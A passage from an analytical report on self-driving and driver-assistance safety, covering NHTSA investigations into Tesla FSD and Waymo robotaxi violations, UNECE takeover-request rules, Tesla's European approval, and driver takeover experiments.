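The 0.5% figure should also be treated with some caution, because it must depend heavily on how a stop is defined, and Elluswamy gave no definition in Kothari's account. Most passengers would say that a driver who slows to 1 km/h for half a second has stopped, but the wheel sensors would still register movement. The figure also affects how large the correction must be. If 20% of drivers stop, a policy that always takes the most likely action will learn to stop only if each full stop counts just over 4 times as much as a roll, instead of more than 199 times. Either way, the policy would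 roll without the correction, so the argument that cars can learn this habit doesn't depend on Elluswamy's exact figure.

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a later crash in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. According to the article, Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but the public record does not show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, so the cause is unclear. Tesla did not design basic Autopilot to stop for signs, so if the driver was using it, the software did nothing unusual and the driver was the only safeguard. If the driver was using FSD, the car may have missed the sign or seen it and decided wrongly, and copying human drivers is one of several possible explanations. Running the sign at speed would fit that explanation poorly, because people who fail to stop usually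 slow down and roll through.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), Hill and Parkinson describe three further deaths with the same ambiguity and question how much anyone can learn from redacted federal crash records.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened PE25012, its main investigation of FSD's traffic violations, which covers an estimated 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 44 from owners' complaints and 14 from news stories and from crash reports that Tesla had to file. Fourteen of the 58 incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed no one.

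Companies filed the crash reports under a 2021 standing order that requires them to tell NHTSA about certain crashes that happen while automated driving or driver assistance is on. The table shows the allegations in the reports. Some complaints describe more than one violation, so they appear in more than one row.

| What the car did | Owners' complaints | Tesla's crash reports | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
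| Went through a red light, did not stop fully or stay stopped, or showed the wrong light on its screen | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The red-light reports probably have several causes. If the screen shows green while the light is red, the perception system has most likely failed. But in at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. One couple in Florida told NHTSA that their car waited at the front of the queue for about 45 seconds and then, with no cross traffic, accelerated through the red light without warning.

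Drivers speed up to catch a yellow light, or turn right without quite stopping, but few wait most of a minute at a red light and then go. The car in the Florida case was therefore probably not copying a common habit. Causal confusion would fit better. A policy could learn to set off when the cars beside it do, or when the arrow for another lane turns green, since those events often accompany a driver's own green light. This is only a guess, and a misread signal would also explain the complaint.

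NHTSA worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, found that several of the incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. This cluster suggests a local cause, such as the position of the lights or an error in the map, because a habit learned from drivers all over the country should appear all over the country. Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at Joppa, but NHTSA does not describe what it changed. Knowing whether Tesla corrected a map or retrained a network would help identify the cause.

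It is harder to tell whether a car that crosses into an opposing lane learned to do so from human drivers. People do this for good reason when something blocks their lane, and Elluswamy has used that kind of manoeuvre to argue for learning from them. A policy could have learned the manoeuvre without learning when it is safe. Drivers seldom turn into a road past wrong-way signs, so a car that does this looks more like it failed to detect or use the signs.

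FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it and serve as the fallback. NHTSA's main concern is whether the car makes some moves so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to do this. In some of the reports, the car changed into an opposing lane with little notice. Even a fully attentive driver can lose a second or two working out what the car is doing.

### The questions NHTSA put to Tesla

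In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla 11 requests for information. By then, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In the last request, it asks Tesla what causes the alleged defect, how the failure happens, and whether an attentive driver could intervene in time.

Another NHTSA request would do more to separate the possible causes. For every crash, Tesla has to provide a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. It has to state which lights, signs and lane markings the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether its perception conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what information it gave the driver. This would help distinguish a fault in perception, such as classifying a red light as green, from a fault in the decision, such as classifying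 the light as red and planning to go anyway.

The timeline could not show whether a bad decision was copied from human drivers or came from a shortcut the network learned on its own. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how the drivers in the training data behaved in such places, and none of the 11 requests is directly about the training data. Tesla might volunteer this information in its answer on causes, but it has little reason to.

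Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but it asked for more time. It had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation, and 8,313 results still needed checking by hand, at about 300 a day. It expected to work through the detailed questions at ten incidents a week. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved most of the deadlines, including the one for the answer on causes, to 23 February. Tesla had until 9 March to provide video and crash-recorder files, and until 13 April to provide information on its tests and software changes. It could submit the crash timelines and narratives in stages up to 17 April.

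More than a year after PE25012 opened, the cause of the red-light and opposing-lane incidents still does not seem to be public. The investigation appears to be still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, EA26002, has reached the second stage, an engineering analysis.

### What complaint counts leave out

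Between October and December 2025, the number of complaints in the case rose from 44 to 62, or by 41%. It would be easy to conclude that FSD was getting worse. But the number of complaints depends on three quantities:

complaints = miles driven × violations per mile × share of violations that someone reports

Only the second describes how well the car drives. Owners may have driven more miles with FSD on, and news of the investigation may have prompted people to report incidents from months earlier.

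The 62 complaints could reflect very different rates of violations, depending on how many violations owners report. If, for illustration, the complaints arose from a billion miles with FSD on and owners reported one violation in 100, there would have been 6,200 violations, or one every 161,000 miles. If they reported one in 10,000, there would have been 620,000, or one every 1,600 miles. Dividing the complaints by the 2.9 million cars in the investigation doesn't give a reliable rate either, because that figure includes cars whose owners hardly ever switch the system on.

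NHTSA has asked Tesla for the missing monthly mileage with FSD engaged and not engaged, and for the same history for each car in an incident report. These figures could be used to calculate complaints per million miles, but not the rate of violations. The complaint rate could be compared over time if owners' willingness to complain stayed about the same.

Owners are also more likely to report some manoeuvres than others. They are more likely to report a car that pulls out against a red light, because it frightens them, than a rolling stop, which they would probably have done themselves. The equal numbers of complaints about red lights and opposing lanes therefore don't mean that the two happen equally often. Nor does the near absence of stop signs from NHTSA's list of violations show that FSD stops at them.

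Crash reports depend less on what owners find alarming, but they can arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. If a company reports May's crashes in November, they will be missing from the database in August, and that spring's software will look safer than it was.

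NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition, received in September, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are about 1,000 of these cars. The petitioner supplied only three links to videos. The cars may have copied speeding from human drivers, who do it often. They could also have misread a sign or had the wrong hours in their maps, since school-zone limits often apply only at certain times. NHTSA has so far only agreed to evaluate the petition.

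### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for being too cautious. In late 2025 the company told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had deliberately made them more assertive, because overly cautious cars hold up other people in busy traffic like San Francisco's. Passengers and other drivers noticed quicker lane changes and less waiting.

Some of this probably resembles human driving more closely than before, but Waymo chose the change. When a Waymo squeezes into a gap it would once have passed up, it may be doing what its developers wanted. Their decision matters more for responsibility than whether they carried it out by selecting different demonstrations, changing a reward or adjusting a setting.

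Reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses came at about the same time. Waymo gave NHTSA an explanation for these incidents other than having told its cars to drive more assertively.

### Why the robotaxis passed school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out on the left, and a barrier extended from the front to keep children from walking close to the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children getting off, and drove away down the bus's left side.

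NHTSA opened an investigation based on this one media report. In this case, the agency knew that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and it reasoned that a manoeuvre caught on video once had very likely happened before.

Waymo first explained the Atlanta incident by saying that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a news story from late 2025.

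 In December it gave a fuller account, in the filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of events. The company had long designed its cars to stay out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. For example, a Waymo should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. This design had caused no known problems with school buses. Then, in a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

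After that, a Waymo would sometimes stop correctly for a school bus, then illegally drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It moved to clear the way because its software had determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

If this account is right, a wrong prediction triggered the manoeuvre, which came from a design decision that was sensible in other situations. The cars had not copied it from people, since human drivers who pass a school bus are usually impatient or inattentive rather than trying to help the bus. Waymo does not say what was wrong with the new prediction method, or whether the change involved retraining a network.

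The case also shows why new releases are hard to test. An engineer who checked only the average accuracy of the new predictions could have found an improvement and missed the fault, which appeared only when another part of the software used a prediction in a particular situation. If Waymo's onboard layer for blocking unlawful paths was already running in these cars, it either had no rule for this case or relied on the same incorrect information about the bus.

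Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

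### Violations after the fix

The recall explains at most some of the incidents. *Education Week* (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine illegal passes by Waymos since May 2025. This wording suggests that at least one happened in May, before the August release that Waymo blames.

The passes continued after the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 by late November, and told Waymo in a letter that at least five of them came after the software update. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, an official at NHTSA, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped driving when children travel to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo finished the update on 17 November and the district had written its letter by 24 November, so if all five passes came after the update was finished, they happened within a week. Some may have happened while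 the update was still spreading through the fleet. But by January the district's count had risen to 23, and it was again asking Waymo to stay off the roads during school travel times.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

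The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. The recall query came nearly a year later, and about nine months of that period were term time. Suppose NHTSA knew of 100 incidents, 60 of them after the fix. If those 60 were spread over the nine months, the rate fell from 20 a month to fewer than 7, and the rate per mile fell further if the fleet was growing. If they all happened by the middle of March, the rate fell only to about 15 a month.

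According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin but treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo says that it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but violations may still have occurred, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and then someone who decides to issue a ticket.

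Even a large drop wouldn't establish the causes. If cars with the corrected software still pass stopped buses, either the correction is incomplete or something else is going wrong. Something else did go wrong in at least one case, in Austin in January, when the car acted on a remote worker's mistake. The public record isn't yet enough to attribute the other cases to copying human drivers or to any other cause.

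### Flooded roads and closed motorways

Two more Waymo recalls followed in 2026, both over hazards that the cars failed to avoid. In recall 26E026, NHTSA describes software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. In recall 26E035, it describes cars that may enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

Driving into floodwater is weak evidence that the cars learned from human drivers. People do it too, often after slowing to look at the water, but so would a car that can't judge the water's depth or mistakes it for a wet road. For the construction zones, Waymo plans to update the software so that it detects when the car is in such a zone and avoids entering one. This suggests that the cars had trouble recognising the closure, although a planner that recognises a closure but gives it too little weight would also need an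 update.

Waymo did not have a software remedy ready in either case, so it limited the conditions in which its cars operate. It tightened its bad-weather limits and updated its maps for the first recall, and restricted freeway driving for the second. A company that runs its own fleet can do this within days. This approach also avoids relying on each car to detect situations it can't handle.

### How the violations compare with Waymo's injury record

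Waymo responds to all these cases by saying that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. When questions about the school buses arose in late 2025, it cited a fivefold reduction in crashes with injuries. Its published comparison has since grown to cover 270 million driverless miles.

Waymo compares the number of injury crashes its cars have had with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. At a round figure of four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 1,080 over 270 million miles. A fleet with one-fifth of that rate would have 216. Chance would normally move a count of 216 up or down by about 30, so it can't explain the gap.

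Errors in the human crash rate are a more serious worry. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, whereas people often settle theirs without calling the police, so researchers must estimate how many human crashes are missing. They must also adjust for where and when the robotaxis drive. If these corrections made the human rate twice as high as it should be, the expected number in the example would fall to 540, and 216 would still be 60% lower, so only a very large error would erase the advantage.

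Outside critics are more willing to accept this evidence on injuries than on deaths. US drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected in 270 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over that distance would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. Independent researchers also object that Waymo supplies both the mileage and much of the analysis. They can check its crashes against reports filed with NHTSA, but can't check in the same detail where and when the cars drove. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, including the release that passed school buses.

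Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a good average does not excuse a car that drives recklessly in particular situations. The school bus incidents are a clear example, because Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it recalled, so they would add nothing to the injury count however many there were. A child who steps out from behind a bus depends on every car staying stopped, and a lower crash rate elsewhere in the city does not reduce that child's risk.

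## Written requirements for handing control back to a driver

When testing misses a fault, the driver may be the last safeguard on the road. Many countries outside North America adopt vehicle regulations drafted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), including rules for handing control back to the driver. For Level 3 cars, these rules specify the timing of the handover in seconds. At Level 2, the driver has to notice most errors without any prompt.

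### Who watches the road

The SAE standard separates steering and speed control from a task called object and event detection and response. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, follows the standard in defining that task as detecting, recognising and classifying what is on the road, preparing to respond, and responding. A Level 3 system does the whole task until the driver has taken over, so the driver may look away from the road but must stay able to answer a takeover request. A Level 2 system does only part of the task, and the driver must do the rest.

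### What makes a Level 3 car ask for help

The most detailed rules for a takeover request are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. A car may use such a system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The 2023 version allows speeds up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

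The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control, and the manufacturer must list the types of situation in its application for approval. These include planned events, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, and unplanned but likely ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The system must also request a handover to the driver as soon as it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation, such as the loss of a sensor.

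The system must also request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must check that the driver is available using at least two signs, such as eye blinks, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed two of them within the last 30 seconds, it gives a separate warning, and if the driver doesn't respond to that within 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

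### From request to standstill at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second. The table covers a car at this speed whose driver never responds, on the assumption that the car holds its speed until the minimal-risk manoeuvre begins and then brakes at a constant 4 m/s².

| Time after the request starts | What UNECE requires or allows | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both; films and other entertainment on the car's displays stop | 0 m |
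| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warnings, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal-risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on | 361 m |
| 13 s, normally the earliest | The car may begin a lane change towards a safer stopping place | 451 m |
| 19 s | The car stands still | 524 m |

The system must aim to keep its braking within the 4 m/s² limit, but may exceed it briefly to jolt the driver into paying attention, or for longer after a severe failure. It may also brake more gently. At 2 m/s², the car would need 28 seconds and about 690 metres in all to stop. From 60 km/h, braking at the 4 m/s² limit, it would stop after 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

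For the first ten seconds after the request to take over, the system has to keep driving, and it may slow down but may not stop without a reason such as an obstacle. It must stay in control because the request comes far too late for the driver to deal with something lying in the road. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. If a stationary lorry comes into range during those ten seconds, the car has to brake for it whether or not the driver responds. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 130 metres to stop, which leaves about half a second to react. UNECE classes braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre and allows full braking if a collision is imminent.

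For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. Under the table's assumptions, that means at least 524 metres before the motorway exit. For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. After a severe failure, the minimal-risk manoeuvre may begin at once.

A driver who falls asleep gets a longer countdown. The system may take up to 30 seconds to deem the driver unavailable, then issue a warning for up to 15 seconds, then request a takeover for at least 10 seconds. A car at 130 km/h could travel nearly 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds and still comply. The regulation sets an earliest time for the manoeuvre after an unanswered request, but no latest time.

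Drivers can take over at any point by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Once a takeover request has started, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. The car must not then switch to a simpler system that keeps steering, which could leave the driver unsure who is in control. If nobody takes over and the car stops, the system switches itself off and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can't switch the system back on until they restart the car.

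The ten-second figure has stayed the same since the 2023 version. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises four later supplements in *UN R157* (2022), and none of the summaries lists a change to the handover times. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how quickly people can take in a traffic scene, which experiments have measured.

### Level 2: no countdown

Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems. The draft text (UNECE, 2024) treats them as Level 2 and requires the driver to supervise both the system and the vehicle's surroundings. Under the version of the UNECE text in EU law, "the responsibility remains with the driver". A Level 2 car may warn of a fault it has detected, but its driver isn't entitled to wait for a warning.

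For some errors this leaves almost no time. Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² towards a stop line, but the driving policy has learned to roll across at 8 km/h. Until the car has slowed to 8 km/h, it moves just as it would if it were going to stop. By then it is 0.8 metres from the line, and it crosses 0.4 seconds later. Even a driver who is watching closely would probably not brake in time, unless cross traffic had given them a reason to brake earlier.

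Some Level 2 systems can also stop the car when the driver fails to respond. In its European application, Tesla describes a sequence of increasingly urgent warnings that ends with "Take Over Immediately" and a controlled slowdown to a stop. Prolonged inattention triggers this sequence, so it won't start when the car makes a mistake while the driver is paying attention.

### Why Tesla asked for an exemption

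Tesla wanted to sell FSD in Europe, where a company needs approval before it puts such a system on the road. Tesla gives three reasons why FSD doesn't fit Regulation 171. The first is that its neural network learns from human driving and chooses a path through "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla calls incompatible with rules-based, deterministic regulations. The other two are the regulation's limits on what the car may do and on the conditions in which it may do it. Tesla argues that these limits keep the system from taking safe actions it has learned.

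The first reason is weak. A regulator can measure how hard a car corners without knowing whether a network or a programmer chose the path, and all five of Tesla's requests concern how the car behaves or how it deals with the driver:

- Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads, provided a camera can monitor the driver.
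- One would let the car start a manoeuvre even when the driver appears distracted or has just received a warning.
- One would let it exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration.
- One would let it drive faster than the detected speed limit in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic.

The request on speed is the most relevant to copied driving, because people often exceed the limit to keep up with other cars and Tesla is asking permission for its system to do the same. It isn't clear from the request whether the policy learned to speed from its recordings or Tesla set the speed some other way. To support the request, Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This shows restraint relative to other drivers, but the system may have learned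 to speed from human drivers in the first place.

Tesla's case for the system as a whole relies partly on the driver. Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system's performance in more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries, with trained staff supervising the car. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of single situations, such as a crossing or a traffic light, with no safety-critical event. At roundabouts, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, so it did not pass about 77.

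For North America, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that this comparison does not adjust for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. It also argues that judging FSD only by how it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization", because driver monitoring and the driver's interventions are part of the safety design. This is reasonable for a Level 2 product, but it means that low collision rates can't show how the driving policy would perform with a less attentive driver.

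### Where the approval stands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). The Next Web describes this as an approval under Regulation 171. For the parts that do not comply with that regulation, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which RDW describes as a way to admit new technology not yet covered by legislation.

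The approval is provisional and initially covered only the Netherlands. According to Electrek (2026), the driver keeps full legal responsibility, and Tesla must report safety-critical incidents and send RDW a performance report at least once a year. RDW says the European and American versions of the software differ too much to be comparable. American crash figures are therefore weak evidence that the European product is either safe or unsafe. RDW also points out that Ford had already obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-off motorway driving.

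A Dutch minister had to explain the approval to parliament in June. The approval authority, RDW, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it collected its own data and analysed data from cars driven in Europe. It also used data from the newest Teslas without the system, presumably as a baseline.

The Dutch regulator RDW has told the European Commission that it will seek EU-wide approval for Tesla's FSD (Supervised), but its head of type approvals gave no date for a formal request (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*). In May, GMT8 Press' *Tesla’s European FSD Push Faces a Regulatory Test* reported that no vote was imminent and that regulators in several countries had raised safety concerns.

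### The new global rules, Britain and China

In June 2026, UN members adopted a much broader set of rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. They voted twice because the rules fall under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

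Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. A UN official also gave a January date in a report carried by CTV News. UN News (2026) had said in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

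Both texts require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and they depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and its monitoring of cars in use. This suits learned systems, whose possible faults nobody can list in advance, but it also lets the company decide much of what to look for.

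Some of the older numbers may carry over to the global text. A May proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would put a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157, into the text's test table for fallbacks. Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 once it has approval under the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts have planned at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

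The global text does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must begin its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and must give the reason in writing if it finds it cannot do so.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a takeover request to give the person in charge enough time to prepare, and requires the car to deal safely with the situation if that person does not respond. The Act left much of the practical detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. China's representative told UN experts in January 2026 that the country's regulation follows the global draft but adds more detailed provisions.

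### Violations that trigger no request

Under Regulation 157, the system issues a takeover request only when it detects a limit ahead, a failure or an unavailable driver. A bad habit copied from human drivers may involve none of these. For example, the regulation requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. A policy trained on drivers who leave one second would follow at 16.7 metres. Its sensors would be working, the road would be ordinary and the gap would match its training data, so nothing would trigger a request.

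The regulation forbids this driving, since it also requires the system to obey traffic rules. But it relies on the manufacturer and the approval tests to find the fault before the car goes on sale. That should work for following distance, because engineers can measure it against a numerical limit on a test track. It works less well for violations that appear only in unusual situations. The data recorder may not reveal them afterwards either. It must log takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, but it is not required to log driving too close or too fast.

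### Missing warnings in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation EA26002 covers Tesla's FSD in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A camera that can't see the road should be easier to detect than unsafe behaviour copied from human drivers. It is the kind of physical limit that takeover requests are meant for, and Tesla already had software to detect it.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes. By the time it moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the investigation included nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system can detect its own degraded state and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The alleged defect has not yet been established.

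In its letter of 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. UNECE regulates much the same intervals for Level 3 cars.

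In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, though Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many unnecessary alerts. NHTSA asks for any studies behind the change. It also asks about updates that reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether those updates made the system miss more real cases of poor visibility.

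Tesla has updated the detection software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer its questions, which also cover Tesla's advertising, including a post that said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when visibility is lost.

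### Asking the policy how sure it is

One proposed trigger is an estimate of the policy's own uncertainty. From the probabilities π(*a* | *o*) that the policy gives to its possible actions, software can calculate the entropy

*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *o*) log₂ π(*a* | *o*)

where the sum runs over all the actions. *H* is zero when the policy is certain of one action. With two actions, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. The car could slow down or request a takeover whenever *H* rises above a threshold.

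The examples from behaviour cloning show that an alarm triggered by high entropy can miss copied habits. At a stop sign where 99.5% of recorded drivers rolled through, a policy that has learned their habit exactly has an entropy of only 0.045 bits, so the alarm would not go off. It would go off where half the drivers passed a box in the lane on the left and half on the right, because the entropy there is 1 bit, although both paths are safe.

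A second method trains several networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting values, and measures how far their outputs differ. The outputs tend to be similar where the recordings held plenty of examples and to differ in unfamiliar situations. This helps catch errors that no recorded driver made, because a car that has drifted out of its lane is probably in a situation the recordings don't cover. It could also have revealed the problem with the two networks that Codevilla and colleagues trained in CARLA, one of which hit the car ahead while the other braked for no reason. But networks that all learned from the same rolling stops will all roll through stops, so comparing them won't reveal the error. They may also share a shortcut, such as staying stopped whenever the speed is zero.

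Developers also have to choose the threshold. Suppose the software checks its uncertainty ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks, independently each time. That gives 0.36 false alarms an hour, so if a real problem arises once every 1,000 hours, drivers will get 360 false requests for each real one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real problems, the same trade-off that NHTSA asks about in Tesla's visibility software.

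Even a correct alarm may come late. If the system is uncertain about something 150 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h will reach it in about four seconds, so the system would need to slow the car by itself while the driver prepares.

### Checking the plan against the rules

The other proposal is a separate program that checks each planned path before the car follows it. At a stop sign, it would check the planned speed at the line and reject any path that crosses without a full stop. The check doesn't depend on how confident the policy is or how common the violation is among human drivers, so it can catch the violations that an uncertainty estimate misses. The car would then take the best path that passes, or brake if none does. It would need to request a takeover only if it kept finding no acceptable path. Waymo's onboard layer works broadly like this, but its cars have no driver who could take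 over.

The checker needs to know where the sign is. If it gets that from the same perception software as the policy, the same mistake can affect both. For example, if the software classifies a red light as green, the checker won't catch the error. A checker with its own sensors or map would be more independent, but would sometimes wrongly disagree with the main system.

The checker also has to look far enough ahead. If it examines only the next two seconds of the planned path, the length that ChauffeurNet produced, a car travelling at 80 km/h would be just 44 metres from the stop line when the checker first detected that it was going to run the sign. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², which UNECE would class as an emergency manoeuvre, and a car close behind might not stop in time. A checker that also tracks the distance to the next stop line can intervene earlier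 and more gently.

Exceptions are harder to handle. Even for lane keeping, Regulation 157 lists four reasons to cross a marking: changing lanes, avoiding a collision, making way for emergency vehicles and passing an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. City streets require many more, and a checker without them will leave the car stuck behind a parked van. Each exception could also let the checker approve a bad path from the policy. Engineers would again have to write the exceptions by hand, although a rule that only rejects paths is easier to write than one that produces good driving.

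Somebody must also decide which laws the checker should enforce strictly. A checker that rejected every speed above the limit would block the behaviour for which Tesla sought its fifth exemption. If it let the car match the speed of surrounding traffic, the standard would again be the habits of human drivers.

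## Experiments on how people take over

Researchers have studied what people do in the seconds after a takeover request, mostly in driving simulators. The car drives itself while the driver does another task, then an alarm sounds and the researchers record how the driver responds. In fewer experiments, the car fails to handle a situation and no alarm sounds, as would happen with a dangerous habit copied from human drivers.

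### Five or seven seconds' warning

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (*"Take over!"*, 2013) put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and gave them a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane, just as a tone and a symbol signalled the driver to take over. At that point, half the drivers were 5 seconds (167 metres) from the crashed vehicles and half were 7 seconds (233 metres) away. A separate group drove the same route manually, without an alarm.

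With 5 seconds' warning, drivers first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3 seconds. With 7 seconds' warning, they first braked after 3.1 seconds and first steered after 3.7 seconds. In the 5-second version, people who were already driving by hand responded in about 1.2 seconds, excluding one person who reacted before the accident came into view.

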